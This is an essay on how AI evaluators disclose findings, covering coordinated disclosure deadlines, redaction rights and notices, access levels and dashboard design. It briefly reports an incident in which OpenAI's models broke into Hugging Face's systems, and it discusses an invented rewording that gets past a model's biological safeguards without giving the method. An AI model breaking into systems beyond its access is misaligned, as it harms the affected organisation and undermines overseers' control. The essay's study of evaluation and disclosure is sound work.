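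Every extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. If ten governments receive a document and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

The framework is based on British and American interests, so it can leave other countries exposed. A government that learns of a new hacking ability only after a model's release has no time to warn its hospitals. Before release, the institutes could send other governments a short notice of what to protect and by when, without naming the model or including any scores.

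### What evaluators need to be told

Evaluators are also an audience, and developers often tell them too little. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers three things evaluators need: access to the model, information about it and enough time. Useful information includes the developer's own test results, what the training data contained and how the safeguards work. Time can be short; Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

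The paper defines three levels of access:

- **AL1:** The evaluator can send prompts and read the replies, with minimal information about the model. This might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **AL2:** The evaluator can also see some of the model's internal data, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receives substantial information. This might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last one.
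- **AL3:** The evaluator can examine all the internals, train the model further and see comprehensive information. This might be appropriate when the decision to release depends on the result.

More access helps evaluators find abilities they would otherwise miss, and can stop them from exaggerating a danger. But evaluators could leak what they learn, or accidentally carry one company's technical knowledge to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and on-site reading rooms.

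The public should at least learn what level of access the evaluator had and for how long. "We found no serious weakness" is much less reassuring if the evaluator spent four days sending prompts than if they had a month with access to the model's internals.

### Report privately, set a deadline, then publish

Software security researchers often practice coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, set a deadline and publish the details afterward. The private report gives programmers a head start on attackers, and the deadline discourages programmers from ignoring the flaw.

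AI is forcing researchers to publish software flaws sooner after reporting them. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, used to allow vendors 90 days for a fix and users up to 30 more to install it. In November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish 90 days after its report, whether or not the vendor had fixed the flaw. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Attackers with AI are now more likely to find the same flaw. They can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so waiting for users to install the patch creates "a false sense of secrecy".

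The companies that receive these reports worried that shortening the deadline immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also thought it might lead them to fix less serious flaws before worse ones that had no deadline, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Project Zero is therefore shortening the deadline in stages. It can still make exceptions to prevent widespread harm, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* records only five in 12 years.

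Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also cites the growing chance that someone else will find the same flaw. From January 2027, the company will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, instead of 90 for all. But Anthropic disagrees with Project Zero on two points. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says it will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Anthropic also sets deadlines by severity, which Silvanovich rejects because severity affects how much damage a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it.

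For AI safeguards, the better policy depends on how people access the model. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, there is little reason to delay publication after a successful retest, except to let other developers check for the same weakness. But people who have downloaded a model need time to replace it. A shorter deadline for severe weaknesses makes sense only if the developer can meet it, because otherwise the most dangerous weaknesses become public first.

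### When fixes fall behind

Coordinated disclosure works only if people can fix flaws about as fast as others report them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses Anthropic's models to find flaws in important software. The project keeps a public ledger of flaws in open-source programs, many of which depend on small teams of maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported a count of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. On 2 November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

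Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on the same dashboard of 629 patches for the 5,087 flaws it had reported. The reason for the difference isn't clear from its definitions. Depending on the count, between 88% and 96% of the reported flaws had no recorded fix.

The backlog exists partly because the reports arrived so fast. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, gave a total of 1,596 reported flaws in May, less than a third of the November figure. In September the ledger had 2,096 reported flaws not marked as fixed, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). If Anthropic updated the ledger promptly, more than half of November's 4,866 were too new to have missed a 90-day deadline. *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026), a German analysis, adds that the ledger leaves out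 flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

Even so, fixes had nearly stopped. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 more fixes in the eight weeks to 2 November, while the ledger gained 4,613 entries. Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. The lead maintainer of curl had assessed 34 of the 45 he received and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Anthropic is short of reviewers too. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

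By mid-November, some of the serious flaws had passed Anthropic's own 90-day deadline without being published. Anthropic gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days. Vendors learn to ignore a deadline that nobody enforces, but publishing a large backlog would have given attackers a list of unfixed flaws.

Suppose a project receives 60 valid reports at once and can fix one flaw every two days. It will have fixed 15 when a 30-day disclosure deadline expires, and attackers will be able to read about the other 45. If the researcher sends the 15 worst first and holds back the rest, the project can meet the deadline, but attackers may find some of the unreported flaws in the meantime. Anthropic now tries to agree on a pace with maintainers before it sends a large batch.

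AI evaluators usually report far fewer weaknesses, but the Belfer Center's count suggests that they often get no public response. Before reporting a weakness, they should decide what they will publish if the deadline passes. For a weakness in a biological safeguard, they should normally publish how severe it is and when the developer learned of it, but not the method. The Forum's rule against publishing such findings before a fix seems to forbid even this, which would remove most of the pressure on the developer.

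### Prove that a finding exists without revealing it

The ledger also shows how an evaluator can make a secret finding checkable later. Anthropic runs the details of each flaw through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Nobody can work backward from the string to the details, and changing a single letter produces a different string. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that only the string and a date appear at first, followed by the severity once the maintainer has the report and the project's name when the deadline passes. Readers can then hash the published details and compare the result with the original string.

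An evaluator could do the same with its full report before showing it to the developer, so that readers could later detect unannounced changes. The string proves only that the text hasn't changed since the string became public, and the text could still be wrong. A short finding also needs random characters added before hashing. Otherwise, someone could hash "60 refusals", "61 refusals" and so on until one matched.

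Project Zero reveals more at the start. Willis (2025) announced that the team would publish the name of the vendor and the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw. For instance, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks, reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January. The security writer Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the policy (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025). Naming a tiny program could tell attackers almost exactly where to look, though naming a product as large as macOS Frameworks gives them little help. Similarly, an evaluator can more safely announce a weakness in "the model's safeguards" than in "the filter for questions about virus growth".

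### The warning about cryptography

An announcement without details is most useful when people don't need the details to protect themselves. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The statement didn't name any algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

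The warning did tell people to switch to the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer forms of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses don't affect those standards, so organizations can switch without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Both companies had planned to switch in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. The warning was urgent because if two companies found these weaknesses separately, someone else might too.

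Anthropic had published more when there was less to exploit. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The December warning caused confusion. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) described the discoveries on 2 December as "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no disaster was imminent. Bitcoin owners couldn't tell whether the discoveries affected the mathematics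 that protects their money. On the day of the companies' statement, Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

Secrecy also prevents most cryptographers from checking the claim. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post about the July findings, explains that a complete attack is easy to verify because the finder can share the code for others to run. A more subtle attack may need a formal proof and experts to examine exactly what it proves. The Rupture Brief objects that only two companies and the officials they consult now know where the internet's cryptography fails.

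The warning was probably still worth giving, since large organizations can take years to replace their encryption and a criminal who found the same weaknesses wouldn't announce them. Some of its drawbacks were avoidable. The agencies could have agreed on one description of the threat without helping attackers. The companies could also have published a hash of their findings and a date for reconsidering how much to release.

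### Seven questions that assign an audience and a date

An evaluator can ask these questions about each item in order:

1. **Who would use it, for what decision, and by when?** If nobody would, keep it private and stop here.
2. **Would publishing all of it do more harm than good?** Include the expected help to attackers, damage to the test and time saved by rival developers. If the benefits are larger, publish it with the main results and stop here.
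3. **Would a less detailed version still support the decision?** If so, publish that version and apply the remaining questions to what it leaves out.
4. **Who can fix the problem?** Send them the full item immediately, and ask them to confirm receipt and give a date for the fix.
5. **Who else needs to check it?** Name the people or institutions, and agree on how they will store it and whom they may tell.
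6. **What would make wider release safe?** Choose an event, such as a successful retest, and a date to review the decision if that event hasn't happened. Decide now what to publish on that date.
7. **Could anyone protect themselves in the meantime?** If so, tell them that the problem exists and what to do about it.

Suppose the evaluator in the invented biology test finishes on 1 April and the developer plans to release the model on 15 May. The evaluator can publish the 62% score in full because it passes the second question. The table shows the results for three harder items, assuming specialists consider 30 of the 200 test questions hazardous.

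| Item | 1 April | 15 May, in the public report | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of rewording | The developer receives it in full and agrees to a retest on 1 May | If fixed, a general description; if not, the severity and the date the developer learned of it | If fixed, the method on 15 June; if not, a review every 30 days |
| Set-up that raised the score to 62% | The developer and a named government institute receive it in full | The hours spent, the use of search tools and the rise from 48% | A review after 12 months |
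| The 200 questions | The institute receives all of them to check | 20 chosen at random from the 170 harmless ones, with the institute's verdict on the full set | 20 more harmless questions each year; the hazardous ones stay private |

The month between the release and 15 June gives other developers time to test their own safeguards against the rewording. At the 12-month review, the evaluator could publish the set-up if ordinary users had already discovered it. The case for publishing the set-up in May would be stronger if the developer were using the 62% score to argue that the model lacked a dangerous ability.

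The plan for the rewording would change if people could download the model. A fix on 1 May would protect everyone who downloaded the repaired version, but a fix on 1 June would leave copies downloaded earlier vulnerable. The evaluator should then keep the method private for longer than a month and tell the businesses running those copies to replace them.

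## Decide who may redact, and make redactions visible

An evaluator might not control what appears in the final report. Developers often want the right to remove material before publication in return for access to their staff and systems. Before starting work, the evaluator should get written agreement on what the developer may redact and what readers will learn about the redactions.

### Five reasons that look the same from outside

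The table gives five reasons for removing something from a report, with examples based on the invented biology test.

| Reason | What the developer might remove | When the reason stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The style of rewording that gets past the safeguards | After a fix and a successful retest |
| Security | How the developer's monitoring system works | When the developer replaces the system |
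| Trade secrets | The training method that improved the model's biology score | When rivals already know the method |
| Legal privilege | A lawyer's advice on whether an earlier release broke the law | When the developer gives up the protection |
| Embarrassment | Evidence that staff knew about the weakness for three months | It never justifies a redaction |

In the Canadian guide from ISED, the principle on withholding details doesn't mention trade secrets, which matter much more to companies than to the public. Anthropic does include them, citing information about computing power and training as examples.

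Readers usually can't tell whether a developer removed a finding to protect a trade secret or to avoid discussing a bad result. Suppose two developers each receive a report with 20 unfavorable findings, and each removes ten findings as "commercially sensitive". Company A's ten all contain trade secrets, and two of them are unfavorable. Company B removes two favorable findings that contain trade secrets and eight unfavorable ones that it doesn't want to discuss. The public sees 18 unfavorable findings about Company A and 12 about Company B, so Company B looks safer, although the evaluator found the same number of problems at both.

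The evaluator could expose this without revealing any secrets by publishing how many of the removed findings were unfavorable (two for Company A and eight for Company B). This wouldn't prove that Company B was hiding bad news, since an unfavorable finding can also contain a real trade secret, but it would give journalists and regulators a good reason to ask about the redactions.

Even an honest developer may have trouble separating its reasons for redacting something. A person familiar with past dealings between developers and evaluators told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, the share of computing power a company devotes to safety could help a rival plan its own spending, but it could also show that the company neglects safety.

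### The arguments for and against a redaction right

Developers have a strong argument for some control over redactions. Evaluators who work inside a company will come across secrets unrelated to their assessment, and may not recognize which details would help a rival or an attacker. The company may also hold information it has promised a customer or supplier it will keep confidential. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that documents such as board minutes and incident reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company shares them, so a company without protection from such disclosure may decide not to share them.

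A redaction right can therefore increase what the public learns. For example, an evaluator who reads 100 documents and can publish facts from 60 will probably inform the public better than one who reads 20 and can publish everything. But if the developer chooses which 40 documents stay secret, they may include all those that would have changed a reader's mind.

Evaluators object that a right to redact gives the developer a conflict of interest, because it lets the developer decide what to withhold about its own system. Redaction also weakens the outside scrutiny that Cotra considers necessary for developing safety standards.

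The right to redact can also influence what evaluators choose to write, and a redaction notice won't show what they left out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's dependence on good relationships with companies affected the project. METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions.

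Developers also choose their evaluators, so they may not invite back an evaluator that challenges every redaction. That is a risk even for METR, which took no payment from Anthropic.

The developers' argument supports a right to remove particular details for specific reasons, but not to remove information just because it isn't public, or to hide that something is missing. Readers who know about a gap can at least trust the conclusion less.

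### What the companies promised and what they asked for

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's.

In private, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the negotiations cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). The two people said the companies worried that findings might reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices would take information to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working inside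 two companies at once.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that demand. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

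The account relies on anonymous sources and describes negotiating positions, not signed contracts. But neither reply rules out redaction, and Anthropic confirmed that it can refuse to approve some reports. New evaluators may need this protection most, since they have the least experience resisting a large company.

On 15 October Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto the six evaluators' conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Both accounts can be true, because a company that cannot block a report may still be able to remove parts of it.

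Amodei's promise also covered "key findings", which need not include the evidence for them. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusion but removed most of the evidence for it. Anyone negotiating an agreement should therefore ask for separate rules on conclusions and evidence.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Limits on access matter as much as redactions because both restrict what an evaluator can publish.

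### Rules that evaluators have used

On 14 October, METR set out its approach to working with AI companies. Its November assessment of Anthropic followed this approach, which let the company redact non-public information but also let METR disclose redactions that mattered. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This approach barely limits what a developer can remove, but it makes it much harder to remove something important without anyone noticing.

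Some earlier terms gave developers more power on paper. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some of its methodology, not its conclusions. Readers can rely on the review more because METR told them this. Without such a notice, readers can't tell whether a report is complete or is missing much of its evidence.

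METR also worked with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company agreed to extra visits to clear up questions about drafts. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The team could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. The public report describes these limits and how significant the redactions were.

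The table compares these terms with the rule that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends.

| Assessment or proposal | What the developer may remove | What readers learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues | Anything, including the whole review | Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Any non-public information beyond the agreed scope and terms | How significant the redactions were |
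| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Whether the redactions affect the conclusions |

The recommended rule is the only one of the four that limits the reasons a developer can give for redacting. It resembles a proposal by Amodei that would let a company redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it was unfavorable. "Commercially sensitive" is still very broad and could cover unfavorable findings, since bad publicity hurts business. A contract could narrow it to information that would help a named type of competitor build or sell a product, and require the developer to explain how.

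### Four levels of disclosure

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also describes four levels of public disclosure:

- **No information.** The public doesn't learn that the assessment happened.
- **A statement.** The evaluator names the developer and gives the purpose and dates.
- **A summary report.** The evaluator adds the main findings, the access it received, important limitations and its recommendations.
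- **A detailed report.** The evaluator also publishes its methods, evidence, reasoning and unresolved questions.

The paper recommends a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would get a limited time to point out errors and request redactions, and would then publish which recommendations it will follow. The evaluator would keep editorial control and could publish any remaining disagreement alongside its findings.

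The paper also considers an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. But if ten companies joined and the three with the worst results used the clause, readers would see seven fairly reassuring reports, though they would know that three were missing. METR offered participants in its *Frontier Risk Report* a "silent exit". If companies can leave without any public notice, readers don't know that reports are missing.

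People can also disagree at each level about what counts as important. A company might want to leave out a near miss because nobody got hurt, even though it revealed a serious weakness. The contract should therefore require the evaluator to report near misses above a certain severity.

### Let someone else settle disputes

Someone has to decide whether to redact a paragraph when the developer calls it a trade secret and the evaluator disagrees. Giving the developer the final say invites abuse, but giving it to the evaluator may lead the developer to withhold access next time.

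*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of practice that includes a procedure for ruling on information hazards and a four-level disclosure ladder that accounts for commercial confidentiality. In a small pilot, nine of ten alignment papers discussed their limitations, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, audit or red-team study of its central claim. One person coded all the papers, so the results are only indicative. They suggest that outside checks deserve a formal role, since researchers can be candid about their limitations without anyone having checked their work.

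An evaluator could set up a simple version of such a procedure with three parts:

- **A review committee.** Three people whom both sides accept read the disputed text on the developer's premises and decide within ten working days. At least one should understand the security risk, and none should work for the developer, its rivals or the evaluator.
- **A public log.** For each request, the committee publishes the date, the reason given, its decision and whether the text affected a conclusion. It does not publish the text.
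- **A re-evaluation date.** The committee looks at each approved redaction again after, say, six months. If the reason no longer applies, the evaluator publishes the text.

The log also discourages excessive requests. If the committee rejects 18 of a company's 20 claims of trade secrecy, readers will doubt its next claim. The procedure takes time and gives three more people access to secrets, so it makes sense only for redactions that could change a conclusion.

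Readers also need to know how much work went into a verdict they can't check. Researchers have proposed four assurance levels for audits of AI developers, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that could detect deception by the developer. Publishing the level would help readers judge how far to trust a clean result, but it would not make up for missing evidence, because even a thorough auditor can reason badly.

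### What the law requires and allows

California's SB-53, enacted in September 2025, comes closest to requiring a redaction notice. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and explains how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the concerns behind it allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

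This rule has two important gaps. A developer doesn't have to disclose whether a redaction affects a conclusion, and the rule covers the developer's own documents, not an outside evaluator's report. Developers also send summaries to the state about the risks of using their models internally, but the law exempts those summaries from public records requests.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers later amended it to follow California's law more closely. It also requires large developers to publish a framework, and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on auditing by requiring a yearly outside audit of whether large frontier developers comply with the law. It also requires them to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks. An auditor hired under the law should settle in its contract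 which parts of the audit it may publish itself.

In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, subject to conditions in the code. They send the EU's AI Office a full report on each model and publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU therefore relies more than California does on a regulator reading the full evidence, and less on the public.

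These rules don't prevent an evaluator from negotiating better terms. A contract could take California's duty to describe and justify each redaction, apply it to the evaluator's report, and also require a statement of whether the redaction matters.

### A government that withheld its own rules

Governments can also be too secretive. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it decided not to publish the framework and planned to share the details only with participating companies. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies that weren't briefed might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Officials also told companies they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

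Outsiders could not tell why the White House AI framework was secret. Fortune (2026) noted that the administration might have national security reasons, might not want outside experts' input, or might have another reason. More than two dozen organizations from the left and right then asked for the framework's release, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

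The secrecy extended to results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials told CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out an executive order.

The government may have good reasons to keep test questions and attack methods secret, but it has a much weaker case for withholding the subjects it tests, the threshold for concern or the name of the official who decides. In the invented biology test, telling the public that a model must refuse at least 180 of 200 reworded questions would not help anyone get past the model's safeguards. Without knowing that threshold, the public can't judge whether a model that "passed" met a demanding standard.

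### A model redaction notice

Suppose the developer in the invented test fails to fix the rewording by 15 May, when the evaluator publishes its report. The evaluator leaves out the method. The developer removes a paragraph explaining why it rejected a stronger filter. The evaluator could print this notice next to the finding:

| Field | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| Finding | One style of rewording gets past most of the model's biological safeguards. Severity: high. The developer learned of it on 1 April and has not fixed it. |
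| Removed by the evaluator | The style of rewording and all successful transcripts. Reason: misuse. |
| Removed by the developer | One paragraph about its choice of filter. Reason given: trade secrets. The evaluator disagreed and offered a shorter version, which the developer refused. |
| Unfavorable to the developer | Both removals. |
| Effect on the conclusion | The evaluator puts the chance that the safeguards are inadequate at 90%. The public evidence alone would support about 60%. The missing method and transcripts account for nearly all of the difference. |
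| Access refused | The developer did not let the evaluator interview the team that chose the filter. |
| Independent check | A named government institute read the full text on 8 May and agreed with the conclusion. |
| Proof of the original | A hash of the full text, published before the developer reviewed it. |
| Next review | 14 June. The evaluator will announce whether the weakness still works and whether either removal is still justified. |

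Giving the two percentages is more useful than just calling a redaction "material". A reader who trusts the evaluator can use 90%, while one who doesn't can start from 60% and look at the public evidence. The gap also shows how much the conclusion depends on trusting the evaluator.

The developer may object that the notice reveals too much. METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information it had agreed to remove. The evaluator could then shorten the description to "one further removal" and keep the reason, the effect on the conclusion and the review date. The contract should guarantee at least those three fields. If the developer won't agree to them, the evaluator should refuse to put its name to a public conclusion, because readers couldn't tell how much of the evidence was missing.

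## Specify the dashboard field by field

Unlike a redaction notice, which covers one finding, a dashboard shows results for many models in the same format, so a badly chosen field is a problem in every entry. The builder should choose the fields before collecting any results, when nobody knows which developer a field will make look bad.

### Six tests for each field

A field is one item that the dashboard shows for every model, such as the evaluator's name or the size of the test. Each field should pass six tests:

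1. A named user needs it. "The public" is too vague, but "a hospital's purchasing manager" is specific enough.
2. It could change that user's decision. Write down two values the field might plausibly take. If the user would do the same thing either way, leave the field out.
3. Its expected harm is smaller than its benefit. If not, try a less detailed version or a smaller audience.
4. It stays valid once it is public. Work out how a developer could improve the value without improving the model, and whether another field would expose this.
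5. A lay reader won't misread it. Show a draft to ten people who don't work in AI and ask each of them to explain it.
6. Anything withheld leaves a visible entry. The field stays on the page with the word "withheld", a reason and a review date.

Ten testers will reliably catch only common misreadings. If 30% of readers would misunderstand a field, the chance that all ten testers get it right is about 3% (0.7¹⁰). If only 10% would misunderstand it, that chance rises to 35%, so after launch the builder should keep checking whether readers understand the fields.

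The first two tests could exclude too much if the builder thinks only of buyers. A purchasing manager would never open the raw data and analysis code that METR publishes for its time-horizon graph, but statisticians have used such data to work out how far to trust the graph. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, which METR had treated as exact. The rate of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the scores of individual models were much less certain. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the scores by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A buyer comparing two models should know about this uncertainty, even if somebody else has to calculate it.

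### What four dashboards show and leave out

METR's graph, Epoch AI's copy of it, the EvalEval Coalition's Evaluation Cards and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are all public, but they have quite different purposes.

| Dashboard | What it shows | What it leaves out | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | The length of software task at which METR expects each model to succeed 50% or 80% of the time; data, code and a change log | Safeguards, and many recent models | METR added a model on 8 May 2026 and released a new version of the graph on 20 November |
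| Epoch AI's copy | METR's figures and a note on the method | Any new measurement of its own | Depends on METR's updates |
| Evaluation Cards | About 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, with warnings about missing details | New tests, and results that nobody has published | In operation by June 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A ranking based on several benchmarks combined | The reason for a change in rank, unless readers look at the separate benchmarks | Artificial Analysis revised it in October 2026 |

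None of them is designed to show whether a developer fixed a weakness that an evaluator reported. A new dashboard could usefully show this, since the Belfer Center found so few documented responses.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is unusually clear about its limits. It says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, lists three models METR had not measured and tells readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. It also corrects common misunderstandings, explaining that a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for two hours or do everything a person can do in that time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

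Many people still misread the graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people constantly repost screenshots of it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. A screenshot leaves out the explanations underneath. Even a careful copy can introduce a mistake. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* wrongly describes a model's score as based on the longest task it can complete, though the method note on the same page correctly describes a curve that METR fits to successes and failures on many tasks. A builder should therefore put the most important warning inside the image, and run the lay-reader test on a screenshot of the dashboard as well as on the full page.

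The graph's scale can mislead too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases and would look the same on a graph that gives equal space to equal multiples.

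METR's new version adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Readers who saw only the software tasks could easily have expected models to do better.

Evaluation Cards traces each score to the exact part of a test behind it. For example, a headline score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH" is for the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500. The EvalEval Coalition found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model and a benchmark, only one organization had reported results. When several organizations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the coalition's 5% threshold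 in about half of cases. Some details may exist in documents that the tool doesn't collect, so the true gaps are probably smaller. But a dashboard that copies scores without their settings will often compare scores that aren't comparable.

Dashboards should show the test version next to every score and start a new series when the test changes. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, entered the Artificial Analysis index in fourth place in October 2026. About a week later, Pearl (2026) reported in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that the model had lost that position after Artificial Analysis updated the index. A reader who saw only the two rankings could think the model had become worse.

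### Reporting standards to borrow from

The dashboard can take its fields from existing standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed standard for biology and chemistry tests, and was developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how evaluators built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people performed, and what the results mean. Each criterion has a minimum requirement worth half a point and a fuller one worth a whole point.

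To get full credit for reporting uncertainty, for instance, a report must give a confidence interval and the number of times the evaluator ran the test. To get full credit for interpretation, it must state which results would have changed the conclusion and whether the evaluator wrote them down beforehand. A developer can omit hazardous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

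STREAM also requires all this information to be in one document. A developer that reports a score from a public benchmark gets no credit for the human results in the original paper unless it restates them in that document. The same rule would suit a dashboard, because a purchasing manager won't search through several papers to find out whether 62% is high.

In 2025, Reed and colleagues applied 23 of the criteria to three model reports. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, fully described elicitation, or specified which results would have changed its conclusion. The developers could have improved their reports a lot by copying each other. Google DeepMind, for example, gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and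 Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals.

One of OpenAI's results shows why the method field matters. On the virology test, its o1 and o3 models both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. When the test's creators used a harder format that required finding all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only the first result would have thought the newer model, o3, was no better. The three reports are now old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed, so current reports may not have the same gaps.

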